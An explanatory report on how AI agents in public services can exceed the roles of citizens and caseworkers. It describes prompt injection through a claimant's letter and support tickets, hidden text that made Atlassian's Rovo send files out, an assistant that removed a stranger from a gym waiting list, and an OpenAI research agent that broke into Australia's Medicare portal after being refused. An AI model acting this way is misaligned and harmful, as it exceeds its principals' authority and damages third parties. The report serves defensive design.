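# Keeping AI agents within the roles of citizens and government staff

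## Who acts for whom when an AI agent uses a public service?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) that can use software as well as write text. For example, an agent can explain how to apply for a benefit, then fill in the form and send it. People have begun to use agents to deal with government, and officials have begun to use them to work through cases, so a single benefit claim may pass through several pieces of software that act for different people.

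Public agencies already have rules about who may do what. An agency gives everyone who deals with a case a role, which is a position, such as claimant, representative, caseworker or supervisor, with a set of permissions. Citizen actions are those a person may take in their own case, such as applying, correcting a detail or appealing. Agency actions, such as approving a claim, waiving a debt or opening another person's file, may be taken only by authorised staff or systems. On paper, many of these limits hold without extra checks, because a claimant can't approve her own application by writing "approved" on it. But a database changes a record whenever a program with enough permission sends the right command, regardless of who wanted the change.

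### Rosa's debt

Rosa, an invented claimant, receives housing benefit, a payment towards her rent. The agency paid her too much for some months and wants the money back. Officials call this debt an overpayment. Rosa cannot afford to repay it, and she has also moved house. She uses an AI agent on her phone to deal with the debt and the move.

Her agent may change her address, because a claimant may do that herself. It may also request a waiver, which is a decision by the agency to forgive the debt, but only Daniel, a caseworker, may grant one. Daniel has his own AI assistant, which reads case files and prepares decisions for him.

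Rosa has every right to ask, and Daniel might well agree. But if the debt disappears because a program treated her request as a decision, the public loses money that nobody decided to give up, and Rosa may face a new demand for payment when the agency finds the mistake.

An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for and whose authority it uses, in this case Rosa. The agent's scope is the set of actions, records and dates that her authorisation covers, which here is two actions on one file until the agency answers. Scope can be much narrower than the principal's role. As a claimant, Rosa could also close her claim, but she has not authorised her agent to do that.

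The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to read or change something. One call changes the address and another files the waiver request. With each call, the agent may present an access token to the service, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do and for how long.

### Who is this, and what may they do?

People often use "logging in" to mean two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is signing in, and authorisation establishes what that person may do afterwards. Rosa and Daniel might both sign in with passwords on identical screens, but only Daniel should then see a button for granting waivers.

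The United States is standardising the first of these checks across its federal agencies. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) gave agencies two years to add Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, to the public websites where individuals sign in on their own behalf, or to explain what prevents them. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. He defines authentication as confirming that an account's subscriber "holds one or more authenticators bound to the account", such as a username and password. Identity verification is a separate process that confirms that a claimed identity is valid and belongs to the person claiming it.

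Under that definition, authentication shows that somebody holds Rosa's password, and software can hold a password too. If she shares her login with her agent, the agency's system treats the agent as Rosa and lets it do everything she may do.

Vought's requirement also does not cover websites used only by people who act for others. Where a service is used both by these representatives and by people acting for themselves, the agency may choose whether to offer Login.gov to the representatives, though Vought encourages wider use. The memorandum has no rule for software that acts for a person. An agency that wants to know whether it is dealing with Rosa, her sister or her AI agent must work that out for itself.

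### Four places an agent can stand

| Arrangement | In the example | Principal | Permissions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen's own commercial agent | Rosa's agent files the waiver request | Rosa | Rosa's, or the part of them she has handed over |
| A government assistant for the public | Rosa makes the request in a chat on the agency's website | Rosa, although the agency runs the software | Properly Rosa's; in some designs the agency's |
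| An assistant used by a caseworker | Daniel's assistant summarises the request | Daniel, on the agency's behalf | Daniel's |
| A back-office agent with no person present | A program sorts waiver requests overnight | The agency | Those the agency has given the program itself |

An agent's principal is defined by both whom the agent acts for and whose authority it uses. For Rosa's own agent, both are Rosa. She wants the waiver, the agent makes the request through her account, and the agency's system can refuse the agent anything it would refuse her. The company that sells the agent is not a principal here, even though it built the product and can change it.

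When Rosa types the same request into the agency's own assistant, she is still the one asking, but the assistant may act with the agency's permissions. The agency connected it to its systems, and one powerful connection is simpler to build than a separate credential for every visitor. If the designers limited the assistant to each visitor's permissions, it can do to Rosa's file only what Rosa may do. Otherwise, it can change any file, and the agency is relying on the language model to pick the right one.

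Daniel's assistant uses Daniel's permissions, so it could grant the waiver if the agency lets it make that tool call. Rosa is not its principal and has no right to give it orders, but it still reads what she writes because it has to summarise the letter about her finances in the case file.

The overnight program reads the letter too. It normally works through a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. No employee's role limits what the program may do, so the agency has to set those limits deliberately. Nobody is at the screen to notice if the letter contains something odd.

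These arrangements can also form a chain. Rosa's agent might contact the agency's public assistant, which files a request that the overnight program sorts and Daniel's assistant then summarises. Each message needs to show whose authority it was sent under. If that information is lost along the way, Daniel's assistant receives only text that mentions a waiver. Britain's Government Digital Service has begun experimental work on one such link, in which its public chatbot would pass people on to a department's own AI agent, according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*.

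### A higher role, or somebody else's file

Elevation occurs whenever a system carries out a request from a lower role with the permissions of a higher one. For example, Rosa's request is elevated if it runs with Daniel's permissions, or the overnight program's, and her debt is cancelled as a result. This can happen without her agent breaking into anything. The program that cancelled the debt was allowed to do so, but it used its permissions for someone who lacked them. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy.

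Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy. It occurs when an agent treats text in a message, document or web page as an instruction, although the text's author has no right to instruct the agent. If Rosa's letter included a line telling the reader to mark the debt as waived, and Daniel's assistant acted on it, that would be prompt injection, whether Rosa wrote the line or her agent added it while drafting.

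Access to another citizen's record is a different failure, because the agent's role and permissions stay the same. Suppose Rosa's agent sends a tool call with one wrong digit in the case number, and the agency's system returns the file of a neighbour, Tomasz, because it checked that a claimant was asking but not which claimant. Security engineers call this horizontal privilege escalation, and they call a move from Rosa's role up to Daniel's vertical privilege escalation.

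The two can overlap. Opening another person's file is an agency action, so if Daniel's assistant fetches Tomasz's file for Rosa, that is also elevation. They still need different fixes. A role check stops Rosa's agent from granting waivers but does not protect Tomasz, which requires checking whose record the call names. An agency also cannot forbid all access to other people's files, because Rosa may have appointed her sister as her representative, and the sister would then have good reason to open Rosa's file.

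Three more terms describe ways of keeping an agent within bounds.

- Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its present task needs. Under it, Rosa's agent would receive permission for two actions on her file and nothing else.
- A policy check is a test by ordinary software, outside the model, of whether the rules permit a tool call. However persuasive the letter, the check looks only at the call and the permissions behind it.
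- Step-up approval is an extra proof of identity, or a confirmation, that a service demands before a more consequential action. The agency might ask Rosa to confirm a new address on her phone before it sends letters there. Vought has told the General Services Administration, which runs Login.gov, to explore a related idea: raising the level of identity verification with the risk of the transaction.

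### What government assistants could do in late 2026

The American and British governments both offer the public an AI assistant, and so far both assistants only give information. President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. It draws on roughly 29,000 government websites, answers questions and directs people to the service they need, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Users can upload a government form or letter for help understanding it, as Mint's *America.gov launch* reports. They don't need an account, so the assistant can't verify that a user is Rosa or open her case.

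GOV.UK Chat has similar limits. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) announced its full launch on 14 May 2026 inside the GOV.UK app, and *Download the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2025) also presents it as part of the app. Chat answers from some 80,000 pages of official guidance, and more than 7,800 people had tried it in the weeks after a quiet release in March. *Government launches AI chatbot* (Which?) reports that the tool was 90% accurate in final testing, may not act as a professional adviser on tax, financial or legal matters, and keeps details such as bank numbers out of its logs. It could tell Rosa that waivers exist, though it could be wrong about the conditions, but it could not request one for her.

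Ukraine has gone further with Diia.AI, an assistant in its state app and web portal, Diia, that completes a few transactions. According to Koval's *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, it provides income certificates on the portal, and in the app it provides residence certificates for adults or children and lets users pay traffic fines. Koval is a deputy minister in the department responsible, so her enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but other accounts list the same functions. Users must sign in. Documents with legal force may require the user's digital signature, and for a fine the assistant supplies a payment link, according to 24tv.ua's *ДіяAI меняет формат общения с государством*, which described the app version as an open beta test. The ministry counted 3 million users of the app's agent in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's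 Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

These are real transactions, but simple ones. A certificate repeats what is already in the state's records, and a fine's amount is set before the assistant mentions it. Rosa's waiver, by contrast, requires someone to judge whether she should have to pay.

Some government services in the United Arab Emirates act without a request from the customer. AutoGov, a feature of Abu Dhabi's government services platform TAMM, renews certain licences and medical appointments this way, according to the state news agency WAM (2026). AutoGov falls between two of the arrangements in the table because it serves the citizen, as a public assistant does, but runs with no citizen present, and renewing a licence involves both applying for it and granting it. The emirate of Ajman announced in July that it had used an AI agent to renew a trade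 licence, in a process that first notifies the customer and also renews the commercial tenancy contract where necessary. According to WAM, a national design guide of August 2026 calls for such systems to get the customer's consent before they act and to notify the customer of what they have done.

Government staff also use AI assistants. Abu Dhabi launched GovGPT, a knowledge assistant for government employees, in October. Roman Kyslyi of Ukraine's digital ministry writes in РБК-Україна's *Епоха AI-агентів* that about 80% of Singapore's 150,000 civil servants use a tool named Pair Chat, and that Japan is giving some 180,000 staff a platform that helps draft documents and classify public comments. When an assistant only drafts and sorts, the official still makes the decision. Daniel's assistant has roughly this role until the agency connects it to the button that grants waivers.

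America.gov is due to handle passport applications and Medicare enrolment, but sources disagree about when. Transactions will start later in 2026 according to a White House fact sheet cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform*. FedScoop reports that Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, spoke of 2027, and Mint gives the same year. The later date looks safer. Under the executive order that created the site, Login.gov will handle sign-in and agencies will keep control of their records and legal duties, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). So the portal may one day confirm a person's identity to a federal agency, but the agency will still have to decide what she may do. In Britain, Cummings (2026) wrote in *GOV.UK app* in July that the government was still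 "exploring" how agents might help people complete tasks.

The most ambitious plan is Mira, a personal assistant that the UAE government unveiled on 23 November 2026 as part of a drive to move half of its services to AI agents. The public will get it from March 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026). Officials say Mira will hold people's documents, work out which service they need and apply on their behalf without waiting for a request. They also say the first services will include residency and passports. Applying for residency is a citizen action even when the state's own software does it, and issuing the permit is still an agency action, so the UAE will have to keep the two separate inside its own systems.

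## How can a citizen's request be carried out with the agency's authority?

Software that serves two parties at once can mix up their permissions, a problem much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem and illustrated it with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Without any break-in, one of Tymshare's own programs destroyed the company's billing records while doing what a customer had asked.

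### The compiler and the billing file

The program was a compiler, which turns programmers' code into a form that a computer can run. Any customer could run it and name a file where it would write notes for finding errors. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language. The statistics file was in a directory named SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files there. The billing file was in the same directory.

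The accident took four steps.

1. A customer ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for the notes.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote the notes over the billing records.

The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not whether the customer could. Hardy traced this to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the notes, but no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

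Checking file names would not have solved this. Some customers had good reason to send their notes to other directories, perhaps even to SYSX, and a list of forbidden files would have needed a new entry whenever Tymshare added a sensitive one. Tymshare tried a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the file where the notes should go, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system used capabilities, so he had a stake in that remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem holds whether or not one accepts the remedy.

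*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. These conditions alone are too broad. They are also met when the compiler properly updates the statistics file, which customers had no right to change either, and when Daniel, the caseworker, reads Rosa's request and grants her waiver.

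A citizen's request often should lead to an agency action, as long as somebody with authority has decided on that action. Daniel decides about Rosa's debt, and Tymshare decided in advance that every run should update the statistics. An agency could also decide in advance, for example by adopting a rule that its systems waive all debts below a certain amount. A deputy is confused when it acts without a decision from anyone entitled to make it.

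### Rosa's letter

Rosa's agent uploads a letter about her finances to support the waiver request, which any claimant may do. Daniel opens the case and asks his assistant to summarise it. The assistant's software combines the agency's standing instructions, Daniel's request and the text of the letter into a single input for the language model.

One sentence in the letter tells whoever handles the case to record the debt as waived. The model should report this as something Rosa wants, but it treats the sentence as an instruction and produces a tool call to grant the waiver. The assistant sends the call with Daniel's access token. The debt system confirms that the token is genuine and that caseworkers may grant waivers, then cancels the debt and records that Daniel did it. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and agencies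 from four other countries warn that such records look legitimate, which delays detection.

The letter corresponds to the file name in Hardy's story, and Daniel's permissions correspond to the compiler's. The debt system checked that Daniel could grant waivers, but not that he had decided to grant this one.

Agents are also harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists three differences. A model's choices are partly random, so an agent that ignored a letter one day might cancel a debt because of the same letter the next. The authority is spread over several people, organisations and programs. The harmful request arrives inside ordinary content, such as a document or an email, instead of as an explicit command.

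The third difference matters most for a caseworker's assistant. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the text as data, which the database then never runs. A language model has no such division between data and instructions, because it only predicts what text comes next from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". His example is a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

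Rosa's case is harder than the CV case because people have no reason to put orders in a CV, but someone writing an honest letter in support of a waiver will ask for the waiver, perhaps in the words "please cancel this debt". Daniel's assistant will read requests for agency actions all day, so the agency can't treat a text as suspicious just because it contains one. Rosa could set off the whole sequence without meaning to trick anyone.

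### A public assistant with one powerful account

Rosa might instead sign in and openly ask the agency's public assistant to cancel her debt, with no document involved. But the assistant uses a service account that can change any case, so the debt system receives the request from a program with full permissions and carries it out.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the confused deputy as a case in which an agent uses its own permission to reach a resource that the signed-in user is not allowed to reach. Its example is an employee who asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. The framework defines prompt injection from outside text separately, because the instruction comes from someone who is not signed in.

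The agency needs to check whether Rosa is allowed to have this exact call made, including its case number and amount. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes this from a weaker check, which covers only whether the agent has the tool. An assistant that is allowed to update cases passes the weaker check no matter which case it updates.

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each tool call against a policy. Developers can add such a check, so the audit doesn't show how many working services lack one.

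### A role claimed in conversation

Rosa or her agent might tell the public assistant that she is a caseworker. If the assistant has access to staff tools and the model decides when to use them, a convincing claim may be enough to trigger their use.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a case in which the model itself supplies the proof of a user's claimed identity. A user claims to be the model's developer, and the model replies that it can't authenticate this. The user then asks it to design a test. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, marks the user's replies and declares the user verified, all without checking any record outside the conversation.

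Models sometimes reject such claims. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both refused to comply. But they could check the story only through platforms that the impostor might have controlled, so they would probably have refused a real owner too. An agency can check a user's role more reliably because its staff directory lists its caseworkers. Its system should determine the role from the sign-in and the directory, and ignore what the user says about it in the chat.

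### A request passed to a trusted staff agent

Removing the waiver tool from the public assistant does not help if the assistant can message a staff agent that still has the tool. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent without a permission can ask an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Agents built on language models are especially prone to this failure because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

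Requests also change as agents pass them on. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text calling for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email led to the call.

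The public assistant might turn Rosa's request into an order by shortening "Rosa asks whether you would consider waiving her debt" to "waive debt, Rosa's case".

Authenticating the public assistant would not solve this. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) points out that a sender's identity isn't evidence for the sender's claims and doesn't authorize the action the sender proposes. So the request has to include the original requester's identity and permissions, and the debt system has to check them when it receives the request.

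### An identity linked to the wrong account

Suppose Daniel also receives a benefit from the agency he works for, and the agency has linked his personal sign-in to his staff account. If he gives his own AI agent access to his claim, the agent receives a token with a caseworker's permissions and could approve the claim it was only meant to update.

Every later check works as designed but is applied to the wrong account, even though no text has misled anyone. Before issuing the token, the agency should have checked that the account belonged to this person and matched the role in which he was signing in. The same mistake between two claimants would give Rosa's agent full access to Tomasz's file. Rosa would probably stop if she saw her neighbour's name on the page, but her agent might carry on with the task.

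ASD's ACSC and its partners say that criminals who steal a trusted agent's keys can act as that agent. They also say that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep relying on an approval that is no longer valid. A wrong link can last in the same way if the agency checks it only once.

### Memory shared between sessions

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to use in later ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out that an agent saves whatever improves its work, and that nothing separates information that is safe to share from information that is sensitive to one user.

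If all users' notes go into one store, a search can return somebody else's entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports this cause of leaks. Tomasz might ask what counts as hardship and get an answer that draws on Rosa's finances, even though nobody had opened her file. Siu and colleagues note that current tests usually clear an agent's context between tasks and so can't reveal such leaks.

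Stored notes can also influence later actions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies attacks in which someone places text in an agent's stored state and the text takes effect during a later, unrelated request. If the public assistant and Daniel's assistant shared a memory, a citizen's chat could leave a note about how the agency treats certain debts, and that note could affect a case Daniel handled weeks later. By then the note would look like the assistant's own knowledge. To prevent both failures, the system has to record who each note came from and whom it concerns, and check that record before any assistant reads the note.

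### A flaw that the agent finds for itself

Rosa's agent may also find its way to an agency action without anyone suggesting it. Suppose the waiver form rejects her request because of a technical fault. The agent tries other ways to complete its task and finds a command that sets a debt's status directly, though no screen shows this command to claimants. The developers assumed that only staff software would send it, so the server does not check the sender's role. The server needs to make that check for every command, including those that don't appear on screen.

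A skilled person could find the same flaw, but most claimants would never look. An agent can quickly try many alternatives while pursuing a proper goal. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may find loopholes that meet a goal as worded but defeat its intent. In their example, an agent told to keep a system running without interruption disables security updates. The example is an illustration and does not show how often agents behave this way.

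### Actions that the request does not need

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, offer a single definition meant to cover many such failures. Let $q$ be the user's request and $T_q$ the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action $\tau$ outside that set:

$$\tau \notin T_q$$

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with all their details. If Rosa asks for a new address, the set includes a call that changes the address on her file, but not the same call with Tomasz's case number. In the example of the letter, a waiver is also outside the set, because Daniel asked for a summary, which does not require one.

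One difficulty is knowing what the set contains. Ji and colleagues leave this to an oracle, an imaginary judge that always knows the answer, and admit that the set is "often not known in advance". The set is fairly clear when the task is to write a summary. But if Daniel tells his assistant to sort out Rosa's case, the actions needed depend on what the assistant finds in the file, and might include a recalculation, a letter to her landlord or the waiver itself. There may also be several equally short ways to do the job, in which case there is no single minimal set.

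The paper also narrows its scope by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. This excludes an agent that finds a flaw on its own, although the definition alone would cover that case.

The other difficulty is that $T_q$ depends on the request and not on who makes it. If Rosa tells the public assistant to cancel her debt, the request requires cancelling the debt, so doing it is not escalation under the definition.

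Ji and colleagues do count malicious users among their attackers. In their smart-home example, a guest wants the front door opened. The assistant receives the guest's text along with the owner's instruction, which is only to read out recent messages, so opening the door falls outside the owner's request. If the guest were the only person asking, the definition, read literally, would allow the assistant to open the door.

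### Needed and permitted

An agency therefore has to check whether the request needs each action and whether the person who made the request is allowed to have it done. Siu and colleagues keep these checks separate, using a test for whether an action serves the user's objective and a record of who may access what. Rosa's requests show the four possible combinations of answers.

| | Rosa's role permits the action | Rosa's role does not permit the action |
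|---|---|---|
| The request needs the action | She asks for a new address, and the agent changes it on her file | She asks for her debt to disappear, and the assistant grants a waiver |
| The request does not need the action | She asks for a new address, and the agent also closes her claim | She asks for a new address, and the assistant also opens Tomasz's file |

Only the address change should go ahead without further approval. When Rosa asks for her debt to be canceled, the assistant should file a waiver request and leave the decision to Daniel. The definition by Ji and colleagues doesn't cover this case, but a role check detects it.

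By contrast, a role check finds nothing wrong with the closed claim, because claimants may close their own claims. Rosa could still lose her rent money. The agent exceeded its scope without any elevation, and the agency can notice this only if it knows what that scope was.

Both tests catch the opening of Tomasz's file, but the role check is easier to apply. An agency can write down in advance who may open which files, but not everything that future requests will need.

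The letter to Daniel's assistant fits the table less neatly, because both Daniel's and Rosa's words led to the call. Daniel's role permits the waiver, but his request does not need it. This matches how *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the confused deputy, as an authorised agent put to an unintended use. Only Rosa's request needs the waiver, and her role does not permit it. A role check applied only to Daniel will therefore let the call through, while one applied to Rosa will stop it.

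David C relays a simple rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Daniel's assistant would then lose the power to grant waivers as soon as it read Rosa's letter. Even if Daniel agreed to a waiver, he would have to grant it himself.

Siu and colleagues would instead trace each action to the text that caused it, though they concede that the cause has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. They are also inconsistent about when outside text may cause an action. They call it a violation when text on a recipe website determines which of the user's payment cards is charged, even if the user wanted the purchase. Yet their combined formula allows instructions from outside text to be followed whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective. If Daniel has told his assistant to sort out the case, it is unclear which rule applies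 to a letter asking for a waiver. The agency can avoid the question by requiring Daniel to decide on each waiver himself, however broadly he has instructed his assistant.

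## Where has this happened or been demonstrated?

Rosa's letter is invented, but in 2025 a security company staged almost the same sequence with a support ticket instead of a letter. In 2026 another company got an AI office assistant to send out its user's files. Researchers supplied the attack in both demonstrations. Two other cases were live. A customer's AI assistant altered a gym's waiting list, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

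| Case | Who made the request | Permissions used | Missing check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket, 2025 | An outsider who filed a ticket | A support engineer's | Whether the engineer had asked for the action | Demonstration |
| Atlassian's Rovo, 2026 | The author of a document that an employee uploaded | The employee's, through Rovo | Whether Rovo should open a web address it had composed itself | Demonstration |
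| Gym booking, 2026 | A customer's AI assistant | Unclear from the official notice | Apparently, whether one customer may change another's place | Live incident |
| Medicare statistics portal, 2026 | An OpenAI research agent with no account | The web server's own | Whether a public visitor's input could run as instructions | Live incident |

### An outsider's ticket and an engineer's permissions

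Many organisations handle outside requests as tickets, which staff open and answer. Atlassian sells ticket software called Jira Service Management. In 2025 it connected this software to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Staff could then have a model summarise a ticket or draft the reply.

In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of Cato Networks, a network security company, showed how an outsider could use a support ticket to obtain internal data. Their ticket contained instructions for any model that read it. When a support engineer used a model to process the ticket, the model followed those instructions with the engineer's permissions. It gathered data the outsider was not allowed to see and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The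 outsider needed no direct access to the MCP server, because the engineer's routine request led the model to carry out the instructions.

Atlassian had advertised the server as keeping data "within permissioned boundaries". It did so in a narrow sense, since the engineer was allowed to read the data and write in the ticket. But the system did not check whether the engineer had asked for either action. Daniel's assistant also lacks this check when it reads Rosa's letter, so both assistants are confused deputies.

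The attack that Waizel and colleagues demonstrated leaked data but did not produce a decision. They say a malicious ticket could also alter internal data. A leak alone would be serious for a benefits agency, because opening another person's file is an action reserved for the agency.

They also describe a second attack, which they did not stage. Criminals take over a partner company's email account and use it to file a request. Later, a product manager answers the request with an automated reply, and the model adds a misleading comment to every open issue in the company's system. If a benefits assistant could write to every case, one claimant's upload could similarly leave a false note on the files of unrelated people.

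Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, noted that the assistant in the demonstration could read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and considers any tool with all three abilities insecure by design. He advised stopping the assistant from posting replies that an attacker might see, at least until a person had confirmed them. When he wrote in June 2025, he could not tell whether Atlassian had made any fix.

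His remedy would protect Tomasz's file better than it would protect the agency's money. An assistant with no way to send information out can't leak a file to Rosa, but it can still grant her a waiver, because that only changes a record inside the agency. A benefits agency would have to require confirmation for waivers as well as for outgoing messages.

### A document that made Rovo send files out

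Rovo is Atlassian's AI agent and works across its products. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which an employee uploads a guide to managing a backlog of work and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. The guide contains hidden text. Rovo searches the employer's tickets and documents as asked, but it also sends their contents to a website that an attacker controls, without needing anyone's approval.

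Rovo sent the data with its tool for opening web pages. Nothing stopped the tool from opening an address that Rovo had put together itself, so the address could carry data to whoever ran the site. The attack worked even in organisations that had switched off web search for Rovo, because that setting left the tool for opening pages available. An administrator who had switched off web search could reasonably have believed that Rovo couldn't reach outside websites. PromptArmor also reported that data could be sent out through the way Rovo displays images in its answers.

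An employee who later returned to the chat would see Rovo's suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak. Similarly, if Daniel's assistant wrote a good summary of Rosa's case but also sent her file to a stranger, he couldn't tell from reading the summary.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the employee uploaded the file containing the hidden text, but PromptArmor says the text could just as easily come from other sources, such as a support ticket or a connected outside service. This matters to a public agency because it can tell staff not to upload documents they find online, but it can't stop claimants from sending letters.

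PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. PromptArmor says Atlassian thanked it two days later and assigned a case number, but did not answer two follow-up messages. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August.

### Another customer's place in the queue

Unlike the two demonstrations, the gym case involved a member of the public using their own agent, and there was no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the country's cyber security centre, published a notice about it on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported it (ASD, 2026). An AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant's user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

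ASD does not explain how the assistant made these changes. The booking system may have let any customer alter another customer's entry, which would be horizontal privilege escalation. Or the assistant may have found a command meant for gym staff, which would be vertical escalation. Either way, the gym's software appears to have accepted a change that the customer had no right to make.

ASD cites the case as an example of specification gaming, its term for the loophole-seeking that its earlier guidance had warned about. It also lists poorly enforced boundaries and software weaknesses among the factors that make such behaviour more likely. The change to the waiting list would not have happened with a better-behaved assistant, or with a booking system that refused it whatever the assistant tried. A public agency controls only its own system, because its claimants will choose their own agents.

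Of the four cases, the gym case is the closest to Rosa's use of her own agent. A private person gave an assistant an ordinary errand, and a stranger lost their place in a queue. Losing a place in a queue for social housing or a public service appointment can do far more harm than missing a class. If Rosa asked her agent to find her an earlier appointment and it removed Tomasz from the list, neither of them might know why he had lost his place. The gym case rests on one news report relayed by one agency, so it can't support much more than this comparison.

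ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to keep a person reviewing what the agent does. A benefit claim is sensitive almost by definition, so if Rosa followed the first part of this advice literally, she could not use her agent for her debt.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian government's own incident had begun almost two months before that notice, although the government did not yet know about it. Medicare is the country's universal health insurance programme, and the agency responsible for it, Services Australia, publishes figures on a public website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this internal agent lacked the safeguards typical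 of OpenAI's public models.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, which also rejected some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Cyprus Mail reported. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The most specific public description comes from an email that OpenAI later sent to Services Australia, which Information Age quotes. The public page for requesting reports had a flaw that let the model run its own instructions on the server, and the model needed no private account or password to use it. According to the email, the agent did three things there:

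- It read portions of internal program files and settings.
- It obtained a list of files.
- It created a small test file and read it back.

OpenAI wrote that its review found no sign that the model had seen individual patients' records, personal details or login credentials, and no sign of deleted data or of a lasting way back in.

Government ministers, as well as OpenAI, have offered reassurance about patient records. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, with no individual claims, benefit payments, bank details or medical histories. An intruder would have had to move on to other systems to take patient records, and Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network.

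The rest of what the agent reached is less certain. OpenAI later said that access was limited to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. But OpenAI's own email also lists program files and settings. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* includes source code and credentials among the things that OpenAI confirmed its model had retrieved. Source code would fit the email's "program files", but credentials would contradict the email. The email deserves more weight because Báo Mới's article is a second-hand account in Vietnamese, but the email is still OpenAI's description of its own model's conduct.

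The incident involved other sites besides the Medicare portal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites.

### From the breach to the tabled papers

On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age used them to reconstruct who knew about the breach and when. The table follows Information Age's timeline up to 15 September, then adds the main public events. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

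| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the flaw is real, and their head of security alerts other technology executives |
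| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency reports it to ASD |
| 24 September | Albanese's announcement in New York, where it is still 23 September, becomes news in Australia |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
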